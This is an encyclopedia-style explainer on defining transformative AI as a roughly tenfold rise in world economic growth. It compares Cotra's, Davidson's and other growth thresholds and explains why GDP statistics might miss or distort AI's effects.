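# Transformative AI defined by world economic growth, and whether human factors could hold that growth down

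## World output, growth rates and what drives them

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that would change the world on the scale of the largest economic shifts in history. By one common definition, AI is transformative if it makes the world economy grow by about 20–30% a year, roughly ten times the present rate. In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson (2021) judged growth above 30% a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain. Sceptics argue that scarce resources, work that only people can do, or laws and habits would delay such growth, lower it or rule it out.

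### Gross world product

Gross world product (GWP) is the inflation-adjusted value of everything the world economy produces in a year. Gross domestic product (GDP) is the equivalent for a single country. Davidson's *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth* (2021) gives two ways to calculate GWP. One adds up all the goods and services people buy, from food to haircuts, weighting each by its value. The other multiplies the world's population by average income. The two totals roughly agree because whatever one person spends becomes someone else's income. GWP therefore rises when there are more people, when each person produces more, or when the things they produce get better.

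Real growth is growth after inflation. In October 2026 the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expected world output to grow by 3.1% that year and prices to rise by 4.7%, according to The Korea Times' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). That would raise the money value of world output by almost 8%, of which only the 3.1% is real growth. The IMF put growth at 3.5% for 2025 and forecast 3.4% for 2027. Growth figures depend slightly on how countries with different currencies are added up, and the IMF's *World Economic Outlook* (2026) has a separate table that weights them at market exchange rates.

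Growth per person is output growth minus population growth. If output grows by 3% and population by 1%, average income grows by about 2%. The distinction matters because the definition of transformative AI uses total output, while the best long-run record measures income per person.

Growth compounds because each year's percentage applies to a base that includes the growth of earlier years. An economy growing at an annual rate g is (1 + g)^t times its starting size after t years, so small differences in the rate lead to very large differences in output over time.

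| Growth per year | Years to double | Size after 10 years | Size after 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 | 1.2 times | 1.5 times |
| 3% | 23 | 1.3 times | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 3.8 | 6.2 times | 38 times |
| 30% | 2.6 | 13.8 times | 190 times |

### A higher level or a faster rate

A new technology can make an economy richer without permanently raising its growth rate. Economists call this a level effect. Suppose an invention lets the world produce 20% more than it otherwise would, and firms take ten years to adopt it fully. During those ten years it adds about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth, raising it from 3% to a little under 5%. In the eleventh year growth returns to 3%, but output remains 20% higher than it would have been without the invention.

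A growth effect is a lasting change in the growth rate. If the additional 1.8 points continued indefinitely, output would be 20% above its old path after ten years and about two and a half times its old path after fifty. The statistics for the first decade would be the same in both cases, so a few years of fast growth after a new technology arrives are weak evidence that the long-run rate has changed.

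Timothy Taylor, managing editor of the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, considers on his blog, Conversable Economist, what would happen if AI made all software free. Spending on software is about 2% of the US economy. Firms and households would save that money and use much more software, so output would rise. But the gain would come only once, because the price could not fall any further.

### Capital, labour and technology

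Growth models start from a production function, an equation that relates the quantity of output to the quantities of inputs. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use a standard one:

Y = A × L^α × K^(1−α)

Here Y is output, L is labour and K is capital, meaning machines, buildings, computers and other equipment. A is technology, defined broadly to include how well firms organise their work. The exponent α determines how strongly output responds to labour, and in a competitive economy it equals the share of income that goes to workers. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) reports that in US private business from 1950 to 2023, labour received an average of 65% of income and capital 35%.

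With those shares, doubling both labour and capital doubles output, but doubling capital alone raises it by only 27%. Each further unit of capital adds less output, a pattern called diminishing returns to capital. If one unit of capital produces 100 units of output with a given workforce, a second unit adds 27, a third 19 and a fourth 16. Davidson illustrates this with laptops. A billion new laptops, given to the workers who would gain most from them, would raise world output. A second billion would still help somewhat. After ten billion, the next billion would hardly matter, because nobody would be left to use them.

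Capital does have one great advantage, which is that an economy can make more of it. Firms set aside part of this year's output to build machines, and those machines increase next year's output. Erdil and Besiroglu call an input accumulable if reinvesting output can increase its stock in this way. The usual equation for the process is:

change in K = s × Y − δ × K

where s is the fraction of output invested and δ is the fraction of the capital stock that wears out each year.

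The equation also shows why investment alone cannot keep an economy growing. With labour and technology held constant, wear and tear rises in proportion to the number of machines, while output rises less than proportionally. Eventually all investment goes to replacing old machines, and growth stops. With the income shares above, a country that permanently doubled the share of output it invests would end up about 45% richer than it otherwise would. This large gain is a level effect, meaning that it does not permanently raise the growth rate.

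Building more machines could in principle sustain growth if a richer economy automatically had more workers to run them. Something like this happened until the late nineteenth century, because more output fed more people, and some economists think this feedback explains why growth sped up over thousands of years. Davidson recounts that from about 1880, people in the richer countries had fewer children as they grew wealthier, so higher output no longer led to a larger workforce. Forecasters now generally take the future workforce from United Nations population projections and assume that output does not affect it. Because the number of workers cannot be raised through investment as the number of machines can, labour is the input that limits growth in these models, and income per person can go on rising only as fast as technology improves.

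To measure technology, economists work backwards from the rest. Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per unit of combined capital and labour. Its growth rate is what remains of output growth after subtracting the contribution of each input:

TFP growth = output growth − (capital's share × capital growth) − (labour's share × labour growth)

Suppose an economy's output and capital both grow by 3% while its workforce grows by 1%. If capital's share is 0.35 and labour's is 0.65, capital accounts for 1.05 points of the growth and labour for 0.65. The remaining 1.3 points are TFP growth. Because TFP is a remainder, it includes much besides inventions, such as better products or shifts of workers and machines between firms.

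Jones and Tonetti find that total factor productivity (TFP) in US private business grew 1.2% a year between 1950 and 2023. Income per person can grow faster than that because better technology also leads to more capital. When capital keeps pace with output, output per worker grows at the rate of TFP growth divided by labour's share of income. With a labour share of 0.65, that is a little over 1.8% a year.

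### Two per cent a year

The most famous regularity in the study of economic growth is the steady rise in income per person at the frontier, meaning the richest and most technologically advanced countries. Economists usually use the United States to represent the frontier. In *The Facts of Economic Growth*, the economist Charles Jones describes how US GDP per person rose from around $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, nearly 17 times as much. That is an average of about 2% a year for almost 150 years, and growth was remarkably steady apart from the Great Depression and the recovery from it.

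Growth in other rich countries has been less steady. Davidson finds the steady trend less striking in England and in Western Europe as a whole. The Nobel Prize's *From stagnation to sustained growth* (2025), a background paper for that year's economics prize, puts growth in Sweden and the United Kingdom at about 1.5% a year over two centuries. By contrast, both countries had almost no growth in income from the early fourteenth century to the early eighteenth.

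World output has grown about 3% a year since 1900, faster than frontier income. Davidson divides this growth into frontier growth in income per person, population growth, and catch-up growth, which poorer countries achieve by adopting methods already in use elsewhere. The IMF's forecast for 2026 fits this pattern, with growth of 2.1% in advanced economies and 3.7% in emerging and developing ones. Catch-up can raise the world total for decades, but it runs out as countries approach the frontier. Growth far above any previous rate at the frontier would require a change there.

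The 2% record clearly counts against predictions of that kind. Electrification, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, semiconductors and the internet all arrived during that period, and none of them visibly changed the long-run growth rate in the United States. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, nonetheless thinks it distinctly possible that automating intelligence would speed growth up. He also raises the possibility that growth might have slowed without those inventions, and that AI may simply be the next one needed to keep it at 2%. The record alone cannot show whether AI would speed growth up, because all of those earlier technologies left people doing a large part of the work.

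### How easily one task can replace another

The elasticity of substitution, written σ, determines how much it matters that people still do part of the work. It measures how readily buyers switch between two inputs or tasks when their prices change. If bricklaying becomes 1% more expensive relative to drawing plans, and builders respond by using 1% less of it relative to plans, σ is 1. If they cut back by less than 1%, σ is below 1.

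Consider a building firm with just these two tasks, plans and bricklaying, equally important and each starting at a quantity of 1. The standard formula for its output is:

Y = [½ × P^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ × B^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

where P is the quantity of plans and B the quantity of bricklaying. (At σ = 1 the formula becomes the square root of P × B.) Now let software multiply the number of plans while the amount of bricklaying stays the same.

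| σ | Output with 10 times the plans | With 100 times the plans | With unlimited plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | no limit |

When σ is below 1, both tasks are essential, and output stays finite even with infinitely many plans. Economists call an essential task that improves slowly, like bricklaying, a weak link. When σ is 1 or above, enough plans can make up for almost any shortage of bricklaying. The firm would surely also retrain planners as bricklayers, which the table leaves out. Retraining would raise the limit on output but not remove it.

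Economists apply σ both to pairs of tasks and to capital and labour as a whole. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can fully replace a person at any one task, provided it is productive enough, but the tasks themselves are poor substitutes for one another. For example, a robot could replace a bricklayer, but extra bricklaying couldn't make up for a lack of building plans. They set σ between tasks at 0.3, citing studies of capital and labour that almost always estimate σ below 1. One literature review puts it at 0.3, and more recent estimates are between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these estimates as upper bounds for σ between tasks because, when labour is expensive, firms can also automate more tasks, which makes capital and labour look more substitutable than the tasks are.

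The estimates come from economies in which machines could not do many tasks, so they are a reasonable guide to partial automation but a much weaker guide to machines that could do everything a worker does.

### What human-level AI means

People usually mean such a machine when they speak of human-level AI, though Davidson notes that forecasters define the term in slightly different ways. For questions about growth, the useful meaning is AI that can do nearly every task human workers do, at a competitive cost. Davidson's list of what AI would have to do before it could drive growth of 30% a year is broad and demanding, and includes cutting-edge scientific research, starting new businesses, and running and upgrading factories.

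The condition about cost matters just as much. An AI system that did an accountant's job perfectly but cost ten times an accountant's salary would have little effect on the economy, because few firms would buy it. In a talk based on his essay, Jones therefore imagines machines that do "every task a human can do, but more cheaply".

Jones also separates AI for cognitive tasks from AI combined with advanced robots for physical ones. AI that works only through a computer could write software, design a bridge or analyse an experiment. Once it exists, its owners can copy it onto as many suitable computers as they can get. Physical work also needs robots, and somebody has to build each one. Many jobs mix the two kinds of task. Computer-based AI could take over a nurse's paperwork and perhaps much of the care planning, but lifting a patient out of bed would still take a nurse or a robot.

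## Transformative AI as a tenfold rise in world growth

The term "transformative AI" is older than the growth figure now used to define it. In 2016 Open Philanthropy was about to make the risks of advanced AI a priority, and wanted a name for the developments that would matter most. In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (2016) chose the agricultural revolution (the shift from hunting and gathering to farming) and the industrial revolution as the most significant events in history. He defined transformative AI, "roughly and conceptually", as AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than one of these.

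### A comparison with two revolutions

Karnofsky conceded that this leaves a great deal to judgement, so he added a more detailed definition that can be met in any of three ways. AI qualifies if it could do, unaided, everything human scientists do in developing a technology that people later credit as the main cause of such a transition. It also qualifies if it could do the tasks that accounted for most of the world's full-time jobs in 2016, or for more than half of its wages, at roughly the cost of employing people. An AI-based technology such as surveillance or autonomous weapons qualifies if it drives the transition itself.

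None of the three mentions economic growth. A surveillance system that permanently changed how governments control their citizens might qualify even if it added nothing to economic output. The scientific alternative depends on what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it that way. Karnofsky thought human scientists might well keep working alongside such systems, because the two together could make faster progress. He also meant the term to be looser than human-level AI. A system that could read the scientific literature, propose hypotheses and design experiments might be enough, even if it lacked many other human abilities.

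In *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”*, Muehlhauser says most people who encountered the definition thought it meant something much smaller. He partly blames talk of a "4th industrial revolution", which usually refers to a far more modest change. To show the intended scale, he charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the first industrial revolution than around the Black Death, the Scientific Revolution, the two world wars, or the second and third industrial revolutions implied by the name "4th". AI that changed this century only as much as electricity changed the last would therefore fall well short of the definition.

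A chart can show the size of a change without setting a threshold for what counts as transformative. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone (2019), in *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence*, collected four definitions in use and found all of them somewhat ambiguous. One referred to "radical changes in welfare, wealth or power", and they asked what would count as radical. They thought it unclear even what a change "comparable to the industrial revolution" would be.

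### How the comparison became a number

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, needed a more precise definition to forecast when transformative AI would arrive. In her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she kept the industrial revolution as the standard and measured it by the growth rate of gross world product (GWP). World output grew by about 0.1% a year before 1700 and about 1% a year after 1850, a tenfold acceleration. The world economy now grows by 2–3% a year so, by analogy, transformative AI is software that would raise this to 20–30%.

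She chose the change in the growth rate as the standard. If the standard were instead how much an era adds to output, the decades since the Second World War would easily outdo the industrial revolution, and a very ordinary future could count as transformative. Eighty years of growth at 1% multiply output by 2.2, while eighty years at 3% multiply it by more than ten. The industrial revolution is remarkable because growth before it was so slow.

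The factor of ten is much less certain than the idea behind it, because it depends on the years chosen for the comparison and on very uncertain estimates of output before modern statistics. Davidson uses a series in which GWP growth first exceeded 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. If the historical rise is measured from 0.3% to 1%, it is only a little more than threefold, and the same analogy would put the threshold for AI at about 7–10% a year. If it is measured from 0.1% to the 3% of the twentieth century, it is thirtyfold, and the threshold would be 60–90%. The economist Ben Jones prefers to measure the historical change in percentage points, which gives a far smaller precedent. It seems best to treat 20–30% as a round figure for a jump about as big as the last one.

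In a footnote to her report, Cotra allows that AI could be transformative without GDP growing as described. A year later, in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), she introduced the term by its impact alone, as software that affects the world as much as the industrial or agricultural revolution did. Karnofsky was less precise still. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting Transformative AI*, his summary of her work for general readers, he describes it as AI powerful enough to bring about a "new, qualitatively different future". People who say they expect transformative AI by a certain year may therefore have quite different events in mind, and only some of them are predicting 20% growth.

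### The condition about profitable use

Cotra defines transformative AI as software that could speed up growth tenfold if people used it everywhere it would be profitable. People who repeat the definition often drop the condition about profitable use. In Future of Life Institute's *Ajeya Cotra on Forecasting Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (2022), she explained that she imagines the developers selling their systems in a free market. In reality they might keep the systems for other purposes, such as a military advantage, and the AI would still be transformative even though the full growth might never appear in the statistics.

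The definition therefore concerns potential growth. Davidson's paraphrase leaves out the condition and describes realised growth instead. He reports Cotra's meaning as AI that drives GWP to grow at around 20–30% a year. Suppose that AI could raise world growth to 25% a year, but governments restrict it so heavily that growth reaches only 6%. That AI would be transformative under the original definition but not under the paraphrase.

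An AI system can therefore meet the definition even if people adopt it slowly. Which other obstacles the condition sets aside depends on what "profitable" means, and three ordinary obstacles show how broadly the word can be read.

If a country forbids AI from prescribing drugs, no firm there can profit from an AI doctor, so in a literal sense the use is unprofitable. On that reading, parliaments could stop AI from counting as transformative by passing laws, even if the software stayed the same. Cotra's mention of a free market suggests that the test ignores bans, which seems the better reading. It is less clear whether the test also ignores milder rules such as safety inspections, which add to the cost of a service but exist even in fairly free markets.

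A customer's preference for people is different because it is part of demand. If patients will pay $100 for an hour with a human therapist but only $5 for an hour with an AI one that costs $10 to run, selling AI therapy loses money even in a completely free market. Such preferences reduce the growth that AI could produce, and enough of them could keep a very capable system below the threshold. But many people might refuse an AI therapist in its first year and accept one in its tenth, so the same software could fail to meet the definition at first and meet it later.

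Profitability is hardest to judge when using AI requires costly reorganisation. A company might save $1 million a year by handing its paperwork to AI, but have to spend $5 million on new procedures and retraining. Ignoring interest, it would be $2 million behind after three years and $5 million ahead after ten. A new competitor built around AI from the start would have no old procedures to replace and could profit at once. Counting only the uses that are profitable this year, with today's organisation, would therefore exclude much of AI's potential that would be included if firms were given time to reorganise.

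Using AI wherever it is profitable would require building an enormous number of computers, and robots for physical work. If every firm tried to buy them in the same month, prices would soar and many of the uses would stop being profitable. The most sensible reading therefore allows time for investors to build the equipment and for firms to adapt, and removes only the obstacles that a free market would not have. Nobody could measure growth under those conditions directly. Observers would have to estimate it, perhaps from a country with unusually light regulation, and they would probably disagree.

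Under this condition, limits on growth therefore fall into two groups. Bans and developers' decisions to withhold their systems can reduce actual growth for as long as they last, but they do not stop the AI from qualifying as transformative. Scarce resources, tasks that AI cannot do and lasting preferences for human work reduce the growth that AI could produce.

### The rival thresholds

Researchers who wanted to argue about growth rather than AI systems generally dropped the condition and defined an outcome. Davidson calls growth explosive when GWP rises by more than 30% in a year, and asks whether this will happen by 2100. He sets no minimum duration. His threshold does not define AI, because growth that fast would count whatever caused it. Transformative AI in Cotra's sense could also exist without such growth.

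Erdil and Besiroglu define explosive growth as a year in which GWP exceeds 130% of its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the previous peak excludes growth that only recovers lost output. If a catastrophe cut world output from 100 to 50 and reconstruction then raised it to 75, growth in the recovery year would be 50%, but the world would still be poorer than before. To meet their definition, output would have to pass 130. They mean output as statistical agencies measure it, under conditions at least as good as in today's richest economies, so that the figures include new kinds of product. One such year is enough, and one of their arguments for explosive growth involves a surge that may well be temporary.

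Besiroglu set himself a harder test in *The Great Inflection?*, a debate with the economist Matt Clancy in the spring of 2023. The test was growth at least ten times the average of the past century, sustained for at least a decade. Clancy noted that if income per person grew by 20% a year instead of 2%, ten years would produce roughly as much growth as ninety years did before, and ninety years was enough "to go from covered wagons to rocket ships".

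Erik Brynjolfsson, Anton Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, three economists who study AI, at first avoided setting a single threshold. In *The Economics of Transformative AI* (2024), they proposed watching many indicators and expected no sharp boundary in any of them. They listed 30% growth as one possible marker and AI that could do 80% of the tasks in 80% of jobs as another. They saw a problem with task-based markers because the set of human tasks keeps changing. Machines have probably already taken over more than 80% of what workers did in 1800.

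*A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* (Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal, 2025), the later version of the agenda, sets the threshold at TFP growth of three to five times its historical average. This is much easier to reach than 20–30% output growth, at least in an economy like the present one. Jones and Tonetti put TFP growth in US private business at 1.2% a year, so the threshold would be 3.6–6%. If labour still received 65% of income and capital grew as fast as output, output per worker would then grow by roughly 5.5–9% a year.

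| Source | Threshold | Potential or realised growth | How long it must last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | GWP growth of 20–30% a year | Potential, with use wherever profitable | Not specified |
| Davidson | GWP growth above 30% a year, by 2100 | Realised | No minimum |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | GWP above 130% of its previous maximum | Realised, in official statistics | One year |
| Clancy and Besiroglu | Ten times the past century's growth rate | Realised | At least ten years |
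| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | TFP growth 3–5 times its historical average | Calculated from realised output | No number of years |

Unlike the other thresholds, the TFP threshold can exclude an economy that is growing very fast, because most AI equipment is capital and TFP growth leaves out what capital contributes. Suppose machines do nearly all the work, so that labour's share of income has fallen to 10%. Output and the stock of machines both grow by 30% a year, and the workforce stays the same size. Capital then accounts for 27 of the 30 percentage points, which leaves TFP growth of 3%, only two and a half times the US average. This economy would fail the test even though it doubles about every three years, and a much slower-growing economy could pass it.

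The case is plausible. In *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”*, their survey of a conference volume, Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek describe a model by the economist Pascual Restrepo in which labour's share approaches zero. They also fall back on describing transformative AI by its abilities, borrowing the phrase "country of geniuses in a data center" from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. A TFP threshold fits best if AI mainly makes existing workers and machines more productive, and worst if it mainly adds machines that replace workers.

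### What "permanent" can mean

A tenfold rise in world growth could not be permanent. Growth of 30% a year for a century would multiply world output by about 250 billion, and even 20% would multiply it by more than 80 million. People still often describe the effect of transformative AI on growth as permanent, which is how Karnofsky thought both revolutions had changed civilisation. Cotra said in her Future of Life Institute interview that some curves fitted to past growth reach infinite output at a finite date, and that a forecaster would have to add limits to them.

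A more useful meaning of "permanent" is that growth stays fast because the way the economy produces things has changed. The industrial revolution was permanent in this sense, since growth never returned to 0.1% a year. The new rate need not be constant, as growth later rose from 1% to about 3%.

Cotra describes two readings of past growth, which imply different futures after AI raises growth tenfold. In the first, hunting, farming and industry were distinct modes of growth, each with its typical rate, and AI would start another. Growth might then settle near 30%, as it has settled near 3%. In the second, growth has been accelerating fairly smoothly all along, and it ran ahead of trend during the industrial revolution. In the series that Davidson uses, growth took more than six thousand years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and about five hundred more to reach 3%. If that pattern continued, growth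 would reach 30% and keep accelerating until it met some limit.

Calendar years alone are not enough to decide whether a growth regime lasts long enough to count. Thirty years of growth at 30% a year multiply output by about 2,600, which would take more than 250 years at 3%. A fast-growing economy will also reach any fixed limit, such as the available land or energy, sooner. If growth stopped after thirty years because of such a limit, it would be strange to dismiss the episode as temporary.

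Another meaning does not depend on growth rates. Gruetzemacher and Whittlestone call a change "practically irreversible" if no group could undo it, however motivated and well supplied with knowledge and resources. Their examples are electricity, because removing it now would probably cause catastrophic loss of life, and nuclear weapons, because their invention permanently changed how great powers fight. A brief burst of growth could easily be irreversible in this sense. Muehlhauser thinks AI could more or less "lock in" an impact on the scale of the industrial revolution well before people experience most of it.

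### Three paths through the thresholds

We can test these definitions on three imaginary futures, each starting from 3% growth. In the one-off gain, AI lets the world produce 50% more, and growth is a little over 7% during the ten years that adoption takes. In the ten-year boom, output grows by 35% a year for a decade and then by 3% again. In the lasting tripling, growth rises to 9% and stays there for the rest of the century. For Cotra's threshold, we assume that these are the growth rates with AI in use wherever it is profitable. For TFP, we assume today's income shares, capital that keeps pace with output, and a workforce that grows by 1% a year.

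| | One-off gain | Ten-year boom | Lasting tripling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | No | Yes, unless the rate must last longer | No |
| Davidson | No | Yes | No |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | No | Yes | No |
| Clancy and Besiroglu | No | Yes | No |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Yes, at 3.4 times the US average | Yes, at 18 times | Yes, at 4.3 times |
| World output after 100 years | 29 times today's | 290 times today's | 5,500 times today's |

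The lasting tripling meets none of the thresholds for output growth, yet it changes the world far more than the boom does, and world output is higher under it after about 48 years. After a century of 3% growth, world output would be 19 times today's. Tripling that rate would leave people almost 300 times richer than they would be at 3%. Karnofsky would surely have called that a transition comparable to the industrial revolution. The numerical thresholds are stricter than the idea they are supposed to express because they measure how fast output grows without considering how long the growth lasts, except for Clancy and Besiroglu's requirement of a decade.

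A one-off gain can also meet these definitions if it happens fast enough. If firms adopted the same invention in a single year, output would rise by more than 50%, which is enough for both Davidson's definition and Erdil and Besiroglu's. Cotra's condition has a similar weakness if we take it to mean immediate use everywhere, because an invention that raised output by 17% once would then produce a year of 20% growth and qualify as transformative. She almost certainly didn't intend this, since a 17% gain is nothing like the industrial revolution. Her threshold makes sense only if the higher growth rate lasts for some years after adoption, though she didn't specify how many.

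A lasting tenfold rise, to 30% or more, would pass every test of output growth in the table. To distinguish it from the boom within the first decade, an observer would need to know whether the growth came from AI rapidly automating a limited stock of human jobs or from machines that could keep producing more machines and better ideas.

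## What a GDP threshold can miss

GDP growth could fail as a test for transformative AI in two ways. Statisticians might record modest growth even as people produce and enjoy many times more than before. Or AI might change the world through something other than production, and then even perfect statistics would show no unusual growth.

### How prices weight growth

Statisticians can't add tonnes of steel to hours of nursing, so they average the growth rates of different goods and services, weighting each by its share of total spending. *GDP and prosperity across technology paths* (Trammell, 2026) gives the example of a good that accounts for 20% of spending. Producing 1% more of it adds 0.2% to real consumption.

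The US Bureau of Economic Analysis, which compiles American GDP, calculates each annual change with weights from two adjacent years and then links the changes into a series, as its glossary entry *Chain-type indexes* explains. Because the weights change every year, a good whose price collapses can lose nearly all its weight, no matter how much of it people use.

Imagine an economy that produces only computing and care. Computing starts with 10% of spending, and its quantity doubles every year for ten years. Care grows by 2% a year. Assume an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so that whenever computing doubles relative to care, its relative price falls by three quarters and relative spending on it halves. The American method then gives these results:

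| Year | Quantity of computing | Computing's share of spending | Measured growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times the start | 5.4% | 8.2% |
| 2 | 4 times | 2.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 8 times | 1.5% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 32 times | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 1,024 times | 0.01% | 2.0% |

Computing grows a thousandfold over the decade, but measured output rises by only 38%, or 3.3% a year. By the end, the economy is growing no faster than the care sector.

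Measured growth here depends heavily on the choice of prices. If statisticians used the starting prices throughout, output would rise about 103-fold, or 59% a year, which is well above every threshold for output growth. If they used the final prices, growth would be 2% a year. Wentworth (2021), in *What Do GDP Growth Curves Really Mean?*, makes the same point about transistors. At recent prices, all the world's transistors in 1960 were worth almost nothing. He concludes that real GDP mostly tracks goods that technology has not revolutionised.

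Fixing the weights at old prices would cause the opposite problem. Trammell, in the discussion under *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* (2025), imagines that someone makes caviar much cheaper and invents a car that runs on it. GDP at the old prices might balloon, yet the world would look much the same. Changing the weights is justified because people in the computing example would give up hardly any care to get still more computing. The low growth figure roughly reflects what the extra computing is worth to them, but it is a very poor guide to what the machines can do.

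### Goods that did not exist before

Trammell thinks GDP has a more basic problem than the choice of prices. It works well as an index of prosperity if everybody has the same tastes and would spend a doubled income on twice as much of everything. Economists call such tastes homothetic. But a billionaire spends a much smaller share of income on basic food than a starving person does, so real people's tastes aren't homothetic.

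Suppose an economy produces only food, and the quantity grows by 5% a year. Then somebody invents the string quartet, and the number of performances grows by 1% a year. People soon have more than enough food, so they spend a growing share of their money on music, and GDP growth falls from 5% towards 1%. They are better off than they would have been without music, but their measured GDP is lower. If they later lost the quartets, they would have as much food as if music had never existed, but their measured GDP would still be lower.

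Trammell's 2025 post gives an example in which GDP growth ends up slower after full automation than before it. An economy starts with one good and grows by 2% a year. AI then automates all production and also makes a new good possible. Productivity in both goods grows by 30% a year for fourteen years. After that, production of the old good doubles every year while productivity in the new one stays constant. By then the old good accounts for only 1/67 of spending, so doubling its production raises GDP by only 1.5% a year. Without the new good, GDP would have grown by 100% a year.

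In a comment on the post, Jess Riedel objected that this result comes from the assumed shape of people's wants, and would appear even if both goods had always existed. Riedel expects fast GDP growth as long as some people have wants with no upper limit, such as exploring other galaxies. Trammell does not consider the example a very strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation. He claims more generally that past experience cannot rule it out. Richer countries and decades are usually more prosperous than poorer ones, but this does not show that the faster-growing of two possible futures would be the more prosperous.

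He suspects that something similar already happens with books. Anyone can open unlimited copies of *The Canterbury Tales* online for free, yet readers spend their money on new books, which remain scarce. If every good eventually became free in this way, but people always moved on to newer ones, output of each good could explode in turn while GDP growth stayed constant.

### Free goods and longer lives

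A person who replaces a $200 tax adviser with a free AI system still gets a completed tax return, but the $200 payment disappears from GDP. The same happens when people do for themselves what they used to buy. If they cook at home instead of eating at a restaurant, GDP includes only what they spend on ingredients and energy, rather than the full price of a restaurant meal.

Surveys could fill part of this gap. Trammell describes GDP-B, a project led by Erik Brynjolfsson that uses surveys to find out how much money people would accept to give up a free product. A perfect survey would solve the usual problem with new goods, but not the problem of the string quartets.

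Erdil and Besiroglu consider the objection that official statistics might miss explosive growth because agencies are slow to include new products and leave out the value of free ones such as Wikipedia. They expect agencies to track the gains from AI about as well as they track the rest of GDP, but they accept that these measurement problems make measured growth harder to predict. Ordinary delays could hardly hide a tenfold acceleration, because if output grew by 30% a year and the statistics showed 3%, they would be missing about 90% of output by the tenth year.

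*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) adds other difficulties, including AI services that cross borders. If a hospital in Kenya uses AI that runs on computers in Norway, statisticians may find it hard to decide which country produced what. This matters more for national figures than for the world total, because the total still includes amounts credited to the wrong country.

Better health is probably the largest gain that GDP misses. Murphy and Topel, in *The Value of Health and Longevity*, estimate that gains in American life expectancy after 1970 were worth about $3.2 trillion a year, or about half of GDP. GDP includes spending on doctors and drugs but not the value of the added years of life.

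*Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, by James Pethokoukis, quotes an example from a paper by Trammell and Charles Jones. Nathan Rothschild, the richest person in the world in the 1830s, died at 58 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today. If AI discovered many cheap cures like this, it could greatly improve people's lives while adding little to GDP.

### Machines that produce for machines

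When Anton Korinek reviewed Davidson's report before publication, he asked, "growth in what?" He points out in *Comments on GWP Growth* that economists designed GDP around human purposes. It counts final goods, meaning what people consume and the equipment that firms buy to produce more. A server farm counts as equipment, but most of what an AI system uses while running, such as electricity and maintenance, counts as an intermediate good and adds nothing further to GDP.

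Korinek compares this to two islands that trade with each other. The humans on one sell oil to the AIs on the other and buy services in return. The AIs' technology doubles every year, but their services are only a small part of what the humans consume, and the AIs' demand for oil raises energy prices for everyone. Human GDP rises modestly, while a measure of the AIs' well-being almost doubles every year. Korinek thinks this could go on indefinitely. He calls an AI take-off with relatively stagnant human GDP one of his central scenarios, and adds that real human GDP might even fall.

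The rule about intermediate goods would not by itself keep measured growth low. Suppose machines produce $100 billion of goods, of which $60 billion are used up in running the machines, $30 billion are new machines and $10 billion are sold to people. GDP counts the new machines and the sales to people, a total of $40 billion. If the whole machine sector doubles every year in the same proportions, its contribution to GDP doubles too. For growth to remain low, the machines would have to use up an ever larger share of what they make, or their products would have to become so cheap that their weight in GDP shrinks, as in the earlier computing example. The analogy also treats the AIs as foreigners, whose production does not count in human GDP. Under present rules, the output of factories run by AI but owned by human firms would count.

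### The value of staying alive

*When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) proposes measuring lifetime well-being directly, through the price people put on small risks of death. If workers want an extra $1,000 a year for a job that kills one more person in every 10,000 each year, then 10,000 workers together receive an extra $10 million for one additional expected death. Economists call that sum the value of a statistical life (VSL).

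A person who dies loses all the well-being of their remaining life. The VSL expresses that loss in money:

VSL = remaining lifetime well-being ÷ well-being from one more dollar

The VSL can therefore rise because life gets better or because an extra dollar matters less. To separate the two, Trammell and Jones look at saving. Suppose people care 1% less about each later year, and save until they are indifferent between spending a dollar now and lending it at 4.7% interest. They must then expect an extra dollar to bring them 3.7% less well-being each year. That gives a simple formula:

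growth in lifetime well-being = growth in VSL + rate at which people discount the future − interest rate

Trammell and Jones calculate that the value of a statistical life (VSL) in the United States grew by 6.0% a year in current dollars between 1940 and 2024. With a discount rate of 1% and an average interest rate of 4.7%, this means lifetime well-being grew by 2.3% a year and was almost seven times as high in 2024 as in 1940. A second calculation, which ties the VSL to income, gives a fivefold rise, while conventional estimates based on real consumption give only about a doubling. The method needs no price index, so it avoids the weighting problems of real GDP. It could also capture benefits of AI that GDP misses, such as better health.

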